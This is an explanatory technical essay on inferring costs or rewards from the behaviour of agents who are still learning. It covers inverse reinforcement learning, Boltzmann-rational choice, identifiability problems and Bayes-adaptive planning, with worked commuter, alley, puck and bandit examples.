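# Inferring costs from agents who are still learning

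## What it means to infer costs from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. The agent can be a person, an animal or a program. An observer watches the agent's choices and looks for a cost function that would make them sensible for an agent trying to keep its total cost low. A cost function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Many authors use a reward function instead, whose total the agent tries to keep high. The two are mathematically equivalent, because a cost is a negative reward.

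In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer writes down the rewards and a program finds good behaviour by trial and error. Often nobody knows how to write the rewards down, but each choice people make reveals something about those rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the problem in economics and machine learning, describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Route recommendations based on the result improved on the earlier ones by 16 to 24 per cent.

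Costs are worth inferring because they stay useful when circumstances change. If a bridge closes, someone who knows how much drivers mind distance and traffic can work out where they will drive instead, whereas a record of the roads they took last year is not much help. Economists use the same method to predict the effects of policies that no government has tried. One team in the survey inferred what Danish car buyers care about under very high car taxes, then used those preferences to predict what lower taxes would do.

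Most of the theory behind such work assumes that the agent is an expert who already knows its surroundings. The theory fits poorly when the agent is a learner, meaning one that is still finding out about its surroundings. Understanding where it fits poorly requires a little of the theory.

### Two roads to work

A commuter takes one of two roads to work each morning. The highway takes 20 minutes when it is clear and 50 when it is jammed, and it jams on one morning in five. The lake road always takes 30 minutes.

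A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual way to write down such a choice. Its states are the situations the commuter can be in: at home, on a clear highway, on a jammed highway, on the lake road, or at the office. Its actions are picking a road at home and, after that, driving on. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. For example, choosing the highway leads to a clear road with probability 0.8. A cost function assigns a number to each state and action, say one unit per minute. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Most versions also have a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that shrinks later costs, but we can leave it out for a half-hour drive.

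A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. "Always take the highway" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at the front door. To compare them the commuter needs expected totals. The highway costs 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26 minutes on average and the lake road costs 30, so if she minds only the minutes, her best policy is always to take the highway. In the language of rewards the two roads have values of −26 and −30. The literature writes such a value as Q\*(s, a): the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible from then on. In longer problems the value of an action depends on the best choices later, and the Bellman equation ties the two together:

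Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q\*(s′, a′)

In words: the reward now, plus the discounted value of the best action in whatever state comes next, averaged over the possible next states.

Real commuters do not take the best road every morning. The standard way to allow for this is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which an agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value). At β = 0 the commuter tosses a coin, and as β grows she comes close to never making a mistake. Take β = 0.25 per minute. The probability that she takes the highway is then

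exp(−6.5) / (exp(−6.5) + exp(−7.5)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.73

For a given β, this number depends only on the four-minute gap between the roads. If the gap were 20 minutes, the same β would put her on the highway more than 99 mornings in 100. That seems about right as a description of carelessness, because people make minor mistakes more often than serious ones.

### Running the choice backwards

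Now suppose an observer knows the roads and the traffic, and can see which way the commuter goes, but does not know her costs. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the general problem of determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of what it senses, and a model of the environment.

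The most transparent way to attack it is Bayes' rule, which Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied to the problem in 2007:

P(costs | actions) ∝ P(costs) × P(actions | costs)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of each cost function given the actions the observer has seen. The right side contains the prior, the probability of that cost function before the observer saw the actions, and the likelihood, the probability of the actions if the agent had that cost function. The Boltzmann-rational model of choice gives the likelihood.

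Suppose the observer is considering two cost functions. In the first, the commuter minds only the minutes. In the second, she also dislikes heavy traffic, which adds the equivalent of 8 minutes to the cost of every highway trip. The highway then costs 34 against the lake road's 30, and the probability that she takes the highway drops to 0.27. Over five mornings she takes the lake road four times and the highway once. The probability of that sequence is 0.73 × 0.27⁴, or about 0.004, if she minds only the minutes, and 0.27 × 0.73⁴, or about 0.077, if she also dislikes traffic, which is some 20 times higher. With only five mornings of data, the conclusion still depends heavily on the prior. An observer who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put about 95 per cent on the dislike of traffic, while one who thought that only one commuter in fifty feels that way should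 put about 29 per cent on it.

Real applications have a continuum of candidate reward functions rather than two. Ramachandran and Amir sampled from the posterior over this continuum with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from candidate to candidate and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. At each candidate, the observer needs the values that an optimal agent would compute under it, so the observer has to solve the agent's planning problem repeatedly, which takes most of the computing time.

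### Where the method came from

Several fields reached this problem separately. Rawat and Rust trace the control-theory version to Kalman's work of 1964, and the economic version to Rust's 1987 extension of models of one-off choices to sequences of decisions. Economists interpret the exponential formula without assuming that the commuter makes mistakes. Some mornings she has a reason the observer cannot see for taking the lake road, such as a parcel to drop off, and she takes that reason into account when she picks the best road. If the hidden reasons follow a Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution, her choices show the same exponential pattern as a careless driver's. The two models differ when there is a sequence of decisions, because the economists' commuter plans on having such reasons again tomorrow, while Ramachandran and Amir's agent plans as if it would never err.

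In machine learning, the first algorithms appeared in 2000, in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterised the full set of reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal, found that it was large, and suggested choosing the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Ramachandran and Amir kept the whole set and assigned probabilities to its members. They also proved that, for a fully known optimal policy, Ng and Russell's answer is the most probable reward function under one prior, which suits problems where most states carry almost no reward.

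A year later, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled driving data, which they called inherently noisy and imperfect. Their method matches the average features of the observed trips, such as miles of highway, and otherwise assumes as little as possible about which routes people take. When outcomes are certain, this makes the probability of a whole route proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Rawat and Rust report that the method correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes in held-out test data.

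Cognitive scientists have studied how people make such inferences about one another. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, showed volunteers animations of figures moving through simple mazes and asked what the figures were heading for. Their model is an MDP in which a step north, south, east or west costs 1, a diagonal step costs √2, and standing still costs 1 until the figure reaches its goal. It assumes that the figure moves Boltzmann-rationally and uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the path. Inverse planning, as this approach is called, also covers inferences about beliefs, but these experiments concerned only goals.

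### Why even an expert's choices fit many cost functions

An observer who watches a perfect expert for as long as she likes still cannot determine the costs. If every action costs zero, every policy is optimal, so the all-zero cost function is consistent with any behaviour. Adding the same amount to both roads, such as five minutes of scraping ice off the windscreen, doesn't change which road is better, and neither does multiplying all costs by ten.

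The commuter's mistakes help the observer a little. A Boltzmann-rational commuter whose costs were all zero would split her mornings evenly between the two roads, so one who takes the highway 73 times in 100 cannot have costs of zero. The observer can also calculate the product of β and the difference in the roads' values, which equals the logarithm of 0.73/0.27. But the observer cannot separate the two factors, because doubling the costs and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. A careful commuter who barely minds the minutes therefore looks exactly like a careless one who minds them a lot. The observer also still cannot infer anything about the windscreen from the commuter's choices.

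Another ambiguity is less obvious but more damaging. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always "explain" behaviour by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability with which the agent takes it. For the commuter, this means a reward of −0.31 for turning onto the highway, −1.31 for turning onto the lake road, and zero for the driving itself. These rewards fit her choices perfectly, but they don't depend on travel time. If the highway starts to jam on two mornings in five, its average travel time rises to 32 minutes and the commuter will take it about 38 times in 100, while the fitted rewards still predict 73.

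What has happened is that the cost has moved from the road to the front door. In general one can pick any function h of the state and replace R(s, a) by

R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

Potential-based reward shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999, shifts reward earlier or later along the agent's path without changing its behaviour in the present environment. The same shift can change the agent's behaviour if the environment changes, which is when an observer most wants to use the costs.

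Observers get around this problem with stronger assumptions or more data. They can assume that one action's reward is known in every state, or that costs depend on only a few features, such as minutes and tolls. They can also watch the same agent in two environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing an agent under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities determines its rewards up to an additive constant.

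### Fixed costs and fixed behaviour

To infer costs from actions, an observer has to assume something about how the two relate. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) makes the same point about inferring a reward function from a policy. The assumptions in the standard method are fairly strong.

One assumption is that the observer and the agent both know the environment. If the observer looks up how often the highway jams, the commuter must already believe the same number. Economists call this rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong assumption. Baker and colleagues made it too, by giving the agents in their mazes a full view of the maze.

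Ramachandran and Amir state their other assumptions explicitly. Their agent tries to maximise its total reward and does not explore, so it never takes an action just to find out what happens. It also follows a stationary policy, which does not change with time or with anything the agent has done or seen. They can therefore multiply the probabilities of single choices together, and the posterior would be the same if the commuter's five mornings came in a different order. Any departure from the best action counts as noise, which serves no purpose and does not tend to fade over time.

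This does not exclude agents that learned in the past. Ramachandran and Amir's experiments used two kinds of simulated agent, one of which had learned its policy by Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm. They deliberately kept that policy slightly short of the optimum. An agent that has nearly finished learning can reasonably be treated as an expert who makes occasional mistakes. The difficulty arises when the agent is still learning while the observer watches.

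People tend to confuse the claim that an agent's costs stay fixed with the claim that its behaviour does. Fixed costs imply fixed behaviour only if the agent's knowledge is also fixed, and a learner's knowledge changes.

A newcomer to town faces the same choice as the commuter. His only cost is travel time, at one unit per minute. At first he thinks the highway jams on half of all mornings, which would make it average 35 minutes against the lake road's 30. With β at 0.25, he takes the highway on about 22 mornings in 100. Traffic reports and occasional trips gradually lower his estimate to one morning in five, and he then takes the highway on about 73 mornings in 100, even though his costs have not changed.

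A learner can also be unsure of the rewards themselves. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who watches films from a range of genres before discovering that they like thrillers most. In one of their models, the true reward function R\* stays fixed while the viewer's estimate of it changes, and the viewer makes Boltzmann-rational choices according to that estimate. They warn that Boltzmann rationality on its own does not model learning or exploration. It describes an agent that fails to optimise fully, and if β is constant, the agent does not get better at optimising over time.

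Fixed costs are also an assumption, since a commuter who has a baby may start to mind the minutes more. But it is a much weaker assumption than fixed behaviour, and it is enough for Bayes' rule, which does not require a stationary policy. The observer can keep a single unknown cost function and replace the probability of each action given the state with its probability given everything the learner has experienced so far. She then has to describe how experience leads to choices, and her answer about the costs will depend on that description. In the newcomer's first week, before he has revised his estimate, four trips by the lake road and one by the highway have a probability of about 0.081, even though he does not mind traffic at all. That is slightly higher than the 0.077 under the hypothesis that the driver knows the roads and dislikes traffic.

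## What goes wrong when a learner is treated as an expert

The newcomer seemed to dislike traffic in his first week because the observer assumed he knew the roads as well as an expert. The same assumption can cause other errors. When a learner tries an option to find out about it, the observer may mistake the trial for a preference or a slip. A learner may also hold back because she is unsure what her actions will do, which looks like a dislike of effort. A small numerical example can show both errors.

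### One trip down the alley

A visitor spends ten days in a town, makes the same trip every day, and cares only about how long it takes. The main road always takes 5 minutes. There is also an alley she has never used. She thinks it has a 0.4 chance of taking 2 minutes and a 0.6 chance of taking 9, and she knows it takes the same time every day.

On average the alley takes 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.2 minutes, so for a single trip the main road is better. But after one trip down the alley she will know how long it takes, and she can use that knowledge on the other nine days. If it is fast she will keep using it, and if it is slow she will go back to the main road. Her expected total is

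6.2 + 0.4 × (9 × 2) + 0.6 × (9 × 5) = 40.4 minutes

against 50 minutes if she never leaves the main road. So she tries the alley on the first day. It takes 9 minutes, and she uses the main road for the rest of her stay.

The observer knows the town well and assumes that she does too. If he sees only the first day and assumes that she never makes mistakes, he has to conclude that something about the alley, perhaps how pretty it is, is worth at least 4 minutes to her. His only mistake is assuming that she knew how long the alley would take.

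Suppose instead that he sees all ten days, and allows for mistakes but not for a liking. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the odds that she takes the main road rather than the alley are exp(4β) to 1. She took the main road nine times and the alley once, so the best-fitting β is ln(9)/4, or about 0.55 per minute. He concludes that she is a slightly careless traveller and predicts that she will take the alley on 10 per cent of future days, although she will in fact never take it again.

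Allowing for both mistakes and a liking makes things worse because, as with the commuter, the observer can't separate β from the alley's net disadvantage. He has to guess β, and his guess determines whether he infers that she likes or dislikes the alley. If he assumes a β of 1 per minute, he infers that she likes the alley as much as she would like saving 1.8 minutes. If he assumes 0.25, he infers that she dislikes it as much as she would dislike losing 4.8 minutes, in addition to the time it takes.

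A longer record changes the estimate but doesn't correct it. If she stayed for 100 days and behaved the same way, the fitted β would be ln(99)/4, or about 1.15, and she would seem twice as careful. Whether the expert model looks wrong also depends partly on the learner's luck. If the alley had turned out to be fast, she would have taken it on all ten days and looked to the observer like a flawless expert.

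### A gentle push

A player slides a puck towards a mark on a table she has not used before. A push of strength u sends the puck a distance bu, where b depends on how slippery the table is. She doesn't know b, and her belief about it has mean m and variance v. The mark is at distance y. She wants to keep the expected square of her miss low, but pushing also costs effort, which adds ru². So she chooses u to minimise

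E[(bu − y)²] + ru²

The expected squared miss has two parts. One is (mu − y)², the squared miss if b were exactly m. The other is vu², the scatter due to her ignorance of the table, which grows with u because a wrong guess about slipperiness matters more when she pushes harder. Her total cost is therefore

(mu − y)² + (v + r)u²

and setting its derivative to zero gives

u = my / (m² + v + r)

Her push depends on uncertainty and effort only through their sum, v + r, so being unsure of the table affects her push in the same way as finding it tiring to push.

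If m = y = 1, v = 0.5 and r = 0.1, she pushes with strength 1/1.6 = 0.625, which on her best guess leaves the puck well short of the mark. An observer who thinks she knows the table sets v to zero, solves 0.625 = 1/(1 + r), and gets r = 0.6, six times the true value. With practice, her variance falls to 0.1 while her mean stays at 1. She now pushes with strength 0.83, and the same observer infers r = 0.2. His estimate of her effort cost has fallen by two thirds although the cost itself hasn't changed, and he may decide that she has become fitter or more competitive. His first estimate also predicts that she will still push with strength 0.625 once she knows the table completely, when she will actually push with strength 0.91.

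Some kinds of uncertainty don't make people hold back. If a draught shifted the puck after every push by a random amount that didn't depend on how hard she pushed, the expected squared miss would rise equally for every u and her best push would stay the same. The standard linear-quadratic model in control engineering has this property. Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference*, contrast it with risk-sensitive control, in which the size of the disturbance affects the best action. A risk-averse player would adjust her push when the draught grew stronger, even with nothing left to learn, so an observer can't treat every response to uncertainty as a sign of learning.

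Schultheis (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, argues that the usual assumptions of full knowledge and a stationary policy often do not fit human behaviour, and that incomplete knowledge can explain why some travellers' routes look suboptimal. Schultheis also argues that people who are unsure how risky it is to wait, and who revise that belief over time, can seem to change their minds about whether they prefer a reward sooner or later.

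### How much damage the wrong model does

In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) measured the damage in simulations, where they could check the observer's answers against the true rewards. Each learner keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state, and all the estimates start at zero. The learner makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on the table, and after each run through the environment it moves the estimates towards what it has just experienced.

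The learners differ in how they use experience to estimate an action's value. A direct-evaluation learner averages the total discounted reward that followed the action until the end of the run. A Q-learner looks only one step ahead, adding the reward it received to its current estimate of the next state's value. A third kind, TD(λ), mixes the two, with λ = 0 giving the Q-learner and λ = 1 the direct-evaluation learner. All of them try unfamiliar actions only because their choices are noisy and their estimates are still poor, so these experiments cover gradual learning but not deliberate trials like the visitor's.

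The observer sees the learner's states and actions but not its rewards. For each candidate reward function, the observer gives a simulated copy of the learner the rewards that the observed run would have produced under that function, and the copy updates its table. The observer then checks how well the copy's new policy predicts the next run. The calculation uses Bayes' rule as it would for an expert, except that the policy changes after every run.

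In the main test, the learner crosses a grid of 25 squares with a hole in one of them and rewards in two others. Moves sometimes slip sideways. Each reward takes one of five values, so there are 25 possible combinations, and the true one has a prior probability of 4 per cent. Giles and Chan simulated 150 learners. When the observer treated a Q-learner as a stationary Boltzmann-rational agent, the average probability he gave the true combination was still barely above 4 per cent after 181 runs.

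He did worst on the earliest runs and improved as the learner's policy approached the one he had assumed. But the posterior multiplies together the evidence from every run, so misleading early evidence still affects it after the learner's policy has settled.

The opposite mistake was about as bad. An observer who treated a stationary agent as a Q-learner also ended barely above 4 per cent, so it isn't safe to assume by default that an agent is learning.

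A roughly correct model of the learner did much better. When the learner was TD(λ) with λ = 0.5, observers who assumed any λ from 0 to 0.8 gave the true rewards a probability of at least 20 per cent. Only observers with the most extreme mismatches in λ did as badly as those who ignored learning, and even they did better than the prior. But all of these observers knew the learner's β and starting estimates, which nobody knows about a person.

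### What a learner can reveal

Giles and Chan also found, to their surprise, that an observer with the right model can sometimes infer more from a learner than from an expert. In their simplest case, an agent chooses between two actions. Action A usually produces an apple and action B a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are swapped. The observer watches the agent choose twice and tries to infer which fruit it prefers.

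A learner's first choice reveals nothing, because all its estimates are zero. If it picks A, happens to get a banana, and then switches to B, that is evidence that it doesn't like bananas. When ε is 0.5, the actions have no effect on the fruit, so an expert is indifferent between them and its choices reveal nothing about its tastes. The learner hasn't worked this out and still reacts to the fruit it got, and this superstitious reaction is evidence about its tastes. The expert's choices reveal more than the learner's when ε is small, and less when ε is large.

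Watching a learner can resolve ambiguities that no amount of expert behaviour would settle. Giles and Chan built an environment with four candidate reward functions that differ only by potential-based shaping, so an observer learned nothing about which was true from watching a stationary agent. The observer came close to certainty when watching a direct-evaluation learner with β = 5 over 500 runs.

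The icy windscreen, which had no effect on the commuter's choice of road, helps show why this works. Suppose she is instead a learner who starts with estimates of zero for both roads and judges a road by the whole morning, including the scraping. After her first trip, the scraping counts against the road she took but not yet against the other one. The more scraping there is, the more the trip puts her off that road, and an observer can see this in what she does next. The inference depends heavily on knowing that her estimates started at zero.

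The visitor's alley trip is also informative if the observer knows what she believed when she arrived. She would not have tried the alley if she disliked it by more than about 2.1 minutes a trip, and she would have kept using it after finding it slow if she liked it by more than 4 minutes. Her preference must therefore lie between those limits. An expert who took the main road on all ten days would have revealed only the upper limit.

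How much a learner reveals depends on the setting. In the grid, the learner could be more informative than the stationary agent at β = 2, when choices are noisy, but the stationary agent was more informative at β = 10. In small randomly generated environments with 16 candidate reward functions, a Q-learner revealed less than a stationary agent in a single run but more in total, and in most cases its total overtook the stationary agent's within 30 runs. An expert's later runs add little because it keeps repeating nearly the same good behaviour. A learner also goes to places an expert would avoid, and the way its behaviour changes afterwards shows how it rated them.

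### Agents whose mistakes never fade

Learning is only one way of departing from the expert model. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied agents with fixed biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism, or an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. They produced each bias by altering one part of the Bellman equation. An optimist, for instance, overestimates the probability of good outcomes when planning.

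Treating these agents as Boltzmann-rational could leave the observer worse off than if he had ignored their behaviour and kept his prior. In the gridworld, a short-sighted agent walks to a small reward nearby because it doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a bigger, more distant one. The observer assumes the agent has seen both and concludes that the distant reward can't be much bigger. A learner who hasn't yet discovered the distant reward might walk the same way, and the observer would make the same mistake about her.

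The study also suggests that the extra information in the 2020 experiments was not unique to learning. In a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever its rewards were, so the observer learned almost nothing about which one it had. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if it cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. Watching that driver removed about half of the observer's uncertainty. Behaviour is informative when it varies with the rewards, and competent behaviour sometimes varies less.

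Chan and colleagues found, as the earlier work had, that an approximate model of an agent's bias often helps a lot. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Modeling the wrong form of short-sightedness was also better than modeling none. But the agents in this study make the same kind of error throughout. An observer of a learner also has to know how much the agent has learned so far, and the study did not test that.

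### Using only the late data

One reasonable defence of the simple model is that researchers can let the learner practise, discard the early part of the record, fit the expert model to the rest, and let the noise term absorb any remaining mismatch. Giles and Chan point out that researchers often let people practise before collecting demonstrations. They add that their own results justify this, because the expert model, though wrong, worked better as the learner settled.

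Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) offer more general support in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They first prove that when actions are continuous, a person's policy can be arbitrarily close to the one the observer assumes and still lead the observer to a badly wrong reward function. But the proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data set, which they consider unlikely in practice.

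Their second result bounds the expected squared error in the inferred reward parameters:

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real and assumed policies

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and here it is averaged over the states the person visits. The number c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that once an action starts to become less likely as a reward parameter rises, it does not become more likely again. Small mismatches also led to small errors in tests in gridworlds and a Lunar Lander game, with simulated biases and with human players.

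The expert model therefore becomes safer to use as a learner's behaviour approaches an expert's. The bound helps little with her early data, where the divergence is large. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single unchanging policy generated all the data, which is roughly true only once her behaviour has stopped changing.

How long an observer must wait before he can safely treat a learner as an expert depends on the size of the cost he is inferring. The observer of the puck player overestimates r by v. Once v has fallen to 0.01, he infers 0.11 instead of 0.1, which hardly matters. If the true r were 0.001, the same uncertainty would make his estimate eleven times the true value.

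Noise can account for some kinds of ignorance, but in the standard model the economists' hidden reasons can't represent a learner's private beliefs. As Rawat and Rust set it out, that model draws the reasons afresh in every period, and earlier choices affect them only through the state that the observer sees. The visitor, however, has doubts about the alley on the first morning but not on the second, because of what she did in between. Rawat and Rust say that a model of learning over a sequence of choices has to include the agent's beliefs in the state.

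The biggest weakness of the defence is that people can stop learning before they know the truth. If the visitor had given the alley less than about a 12 per cent chance of being fast, trying it would not have been worthwhile even for a ten-day stay. Suppose she is that pessimistic and the alley takes 2 minutes. She uses the main road every day, and an observer who knows this about the alley concludes that avoiding it is worth at least 3 minutes to her. Her choices are as misleading on the last day as on the first, so discarding the early data does not help. The same happens if she has never noticed the alley. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues in which a wrong assumption about the options people are choosing from was sometimes catastrophic for the inference.

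Late data can also be uninformative. After the first day, the visitor who tried the alley always takes the main road, which is consistent with the main road being better by a second or by an hour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this more generally for no-regret learners, whose average loss compared with always taking the best option shrinks to zero. Such a learner's latest choice is a good guide to which option is best, but an observer may have no way to find out how much worse the others are. Their proof uses a learner who picks the same option every time, as she might if it were the only good one or if all the options were equally good. Averaging over the whole history can work, but only for learners who keep making revealing mistakes and whose estimates improve fast enough.

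Whether this matters depends on what the inference is for. Skalse and Abate note that we need an agent's true rewards to know what it cares about, but not to imitate it. They also think no realistic model of behaviour will ever be free of error, so they work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inference goes wrong. Fitting an expert model to late data seems fine for predicting which roads an experienced commuter will use next month. It is much less reliable for judging whether she would welcome a new road, or why she avoids one she has never tried.

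### Signs that an agent is still learning

The most obvious check is to split the record in two and fit the costs to each half separately. If the puck player's effort cost comes out at 0.6 in the first half and 0.2 in the second, something has changed, but we can't tell from the split alone whether it was her knowledge, her costs or the table. Learning becomes the more likely explanation if the estimates change quickly at first and then level off, and if they start changing again when she switches to a new table.

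The order of the choices also helps distinguish a learner from a stationary agent. A stationary agent who takes the alley once in ten days is equally likely to do so on any of them. If five visitors each take it once, the stationary model gives a probability of one in 100,000 that they all do so on their first day. Mistakes that depend on experience are also evidence of learning. A learner who has just been stuck on a slow road is less likely to take it again, while a careless driver is equally likely to take it again after a bad trip or a good one.

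Exploration should also increase with the time an agent has left, if the agent plans ahead. For a stay of n days, trying the alley first saves the visitor an expected 1.2 × (n − 2) minutes, so she loses time on a one-day visit, breaks even on a two-day visit and gains 9.6 minutes over ten days. An observer comparing visitors with different departure dates should therefore see more of them try the alley when they are staying longer, and hardly anyone try it for the first time on their last day. Neither a liking for the alley nor carelessness would produce this pattern, because neither depends on the departure date. The simulated learners of Giles and Chan would not show it either, because they never consider what a trial might teach them. The visitor does consider this, so an observer has to work out what the information was worth to her in order to predict her choice on the first morning.

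## Modelling an agent that acts to reduce its uncertainty

The visitor tried the alley to learn from it, and an observer can predict that choice only with a model that assigns value to learning. He has to be able to predict her behaviour from her costs before he can infer her costs from her behaviour. The model therefore needs a rule for how experience changes her beliefs and another for how she chooses given those beliefs.

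### Keeping track of a belief

A belief is a probability distribution over what the learner doesn't know. Suppose the commuter, who knows that the highway jams on one morning in five, turns on the radio before she leaves. The station reports a jam on 90 per cent of jammed mornings and, by mistake, on 10 per cent of clear ones. If it reports a jam today, the probability that there really is one is

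(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

The highway now averages about 41 minutes, so she takes the lake road.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes situations like this. It adds to an MDP a set of observations and a probability Ω(o | s′, a) of making observation o when action a has led to state s′. The agent does not see the state, so she has to choose on the basis of what she has done and observed so far. Her belief b summarises all of that, and after each step she updates it:

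b′(s′) ∝ Ω(o | s′, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each state after her action, and the factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the observation more likely. She always knows her own belief, even when she is unsure of the state. One can therefore treat a POMDP as an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, as *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* explains (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015).

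The radio report is useless by the next morning. The newcomer, though, doesn't know how often the highway jams, and that frequency stays the same from day to day, so whatever he learns about it stays useful. We can treat it as a part of the hidden state that never changes.

A convenient way to write his belief is as two counts, one of jams and one of clear mornings, which start at some value before he has seen anything. His estimate is the number of jams divided by the total, and each morning he observes adds one to a count. (This is a Beta distribution. With more than two outcomes it becomes a Dirichlet distribution, and the counting works the same way.)

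His initial estimate, a jam on half of all mornings, could come from counts of one jam and one clear morning, or from counts of 50 of each. With counts of one, a single additional clear morning lowers the estimate to a third and the highway's average time from 35 minutes to 30, the same as the lake road's. With counts of 50, the same morning lowers the average by about nine seconds. Two newcomers with these different counts start with the same estimate and the same costs, but only the first has much to gain from a trip on the highway. An observer who tracks only the estimate can't tell them apart.

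### Planning with beliefs

The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process makes the unknown facts about the environment part of the state. Its states are pairs, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call hyper-states: where the learner is, and what her counts are. Unknown rewards fit in as easily as unknown transitions, since she can also keep a belief about what each action pays. In either case the value of a belief satisfies a Bellman equation:

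V\*(b) = max [ Σ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V\*(b′) ]

The maximum is over actions. The first sum is the reward she expects now, the second averages over what she might observe, and b′ is her belief after observing it.

Information has value in this model because V\* is evaluated at b′, the learner's updated belief. If she used her present belief b instead, she would plan as if she would never learn anything. With b′, an action with a low immediate reward can still be the best one, because it leads to beliefs from which she will choose better. R includes no reward for knowledge itself, so an observer who uses this model can explain exploration without adding curiosity to her costs.

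When the number of steps is finite, V\* is a convex function of the belief. For a fact that doesn't change, such as how often the highway jams, the average of V\* over the beliefs she might have after an observation is therefore never lower than V\* at her current belief. So she never expects free information to leave her worse off, though she may judge that other information isn't worth what she would give up to get it.

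A policy that achieves V\* is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected reward given the learner's prior. A learner who follows it usually earns less reward than an expert would, because she spends part of her time learning what the expert already knows.

The idea of acting to reduce uncertainty is older than modern reinforcement learning. Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, set it out for control engineering. A control signal steers a machine and also reveals how the machine responds. These two purposes conflict because a stronger signal usually reveals more but steers worse. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish dual control from ordinary adaptive control, which accounts for past observations but not future ones. They also credit Feldbaum with adding the unknown parameters to the physical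 state.

Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, described the same problem for MDPs as intractable in general, and proposed approximating it piece by piece with simpler problems. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, gave the Bayes-adaptive process its present form. De Vries (2026), in *Approximate Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, develops further approximations with automated laboratories in mind, and reports that the recurrent neural networks commonly trained for such tasks do not capture uncertainty properly by Bayesian standards. Whatever uncertainty these networks represent is implicit in their activations, so an observer can still model such an agent as if it had a belief, but shouldn't expect to find that belief stored explicitly.

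### Two pulls

The smallest example of this is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, or arms, whose average rewards she may not know. Here she has two arms and two pulls. The known arm always pays 0.5. The unknown arm pays 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and each pull of it costs her c. This cost could be a fee or the effort of pulling a stiff lever, and it is negative if she enjoys the pull. She knows c, but the observer doesn't. She does not know the unknown arm's success rate and thinks every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

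She starts with counts of one success and one failure, so she expects a success rate of 1/2. Her estimate becomes 2/3 after a success or 1/3 after a failure.

The second pull is the easiest to analyse first. No choices remain after it, so she can ignore what it would teach her and compare the expected payoffs. After a success on the unknown arm, she repeats it if 2/3 − c is more than 1/2 (c below 1/6). After a failure, she repeats it if 1/3 − c is more than 1/2 (c below −1/6). Otherwise she goes back to the known arm.

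Now take the first pull, with c between 0 and 1/6. If she starts with the known arm she learns nothing, pulls it again, and gets 1 in total. If she starts with the unknown arm, she repeats it after a success and leaves it after a failure, which gives an expected total of

(1/2 − c) + 1/2 × (2/3 − c) + 1/2 × 1/2 = 13/12 − 3c/2

This is more than 1 when c is below 1/18. If c is negative, the unknown arm is the better first choice even without counting what she would learn, so 1/18 is the only threshold on the first pull. A planner who ignores the value of information compares 1/2 − c with 1/2, and so prefers the unknown arm only when c is below 0.

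We can also calculate the value of the information separately. Her second pull is worth 1/2 without a trial and 7/12 − c/2 on average with one, so the information is worth 1/12 − c/2. She tries the arm when this is greater than c, the amount by which the trial itself is worth less than pulling the known arm.

Suppose c is 0.03 and she tries the unknown arm. An observer who leaves out the value of information will conclude that c is negative and that she likes pulling the lever, when she dislikes it. The conclusion he should draw instead depends on his prior over c and on whether he knows her prior over the success rate.

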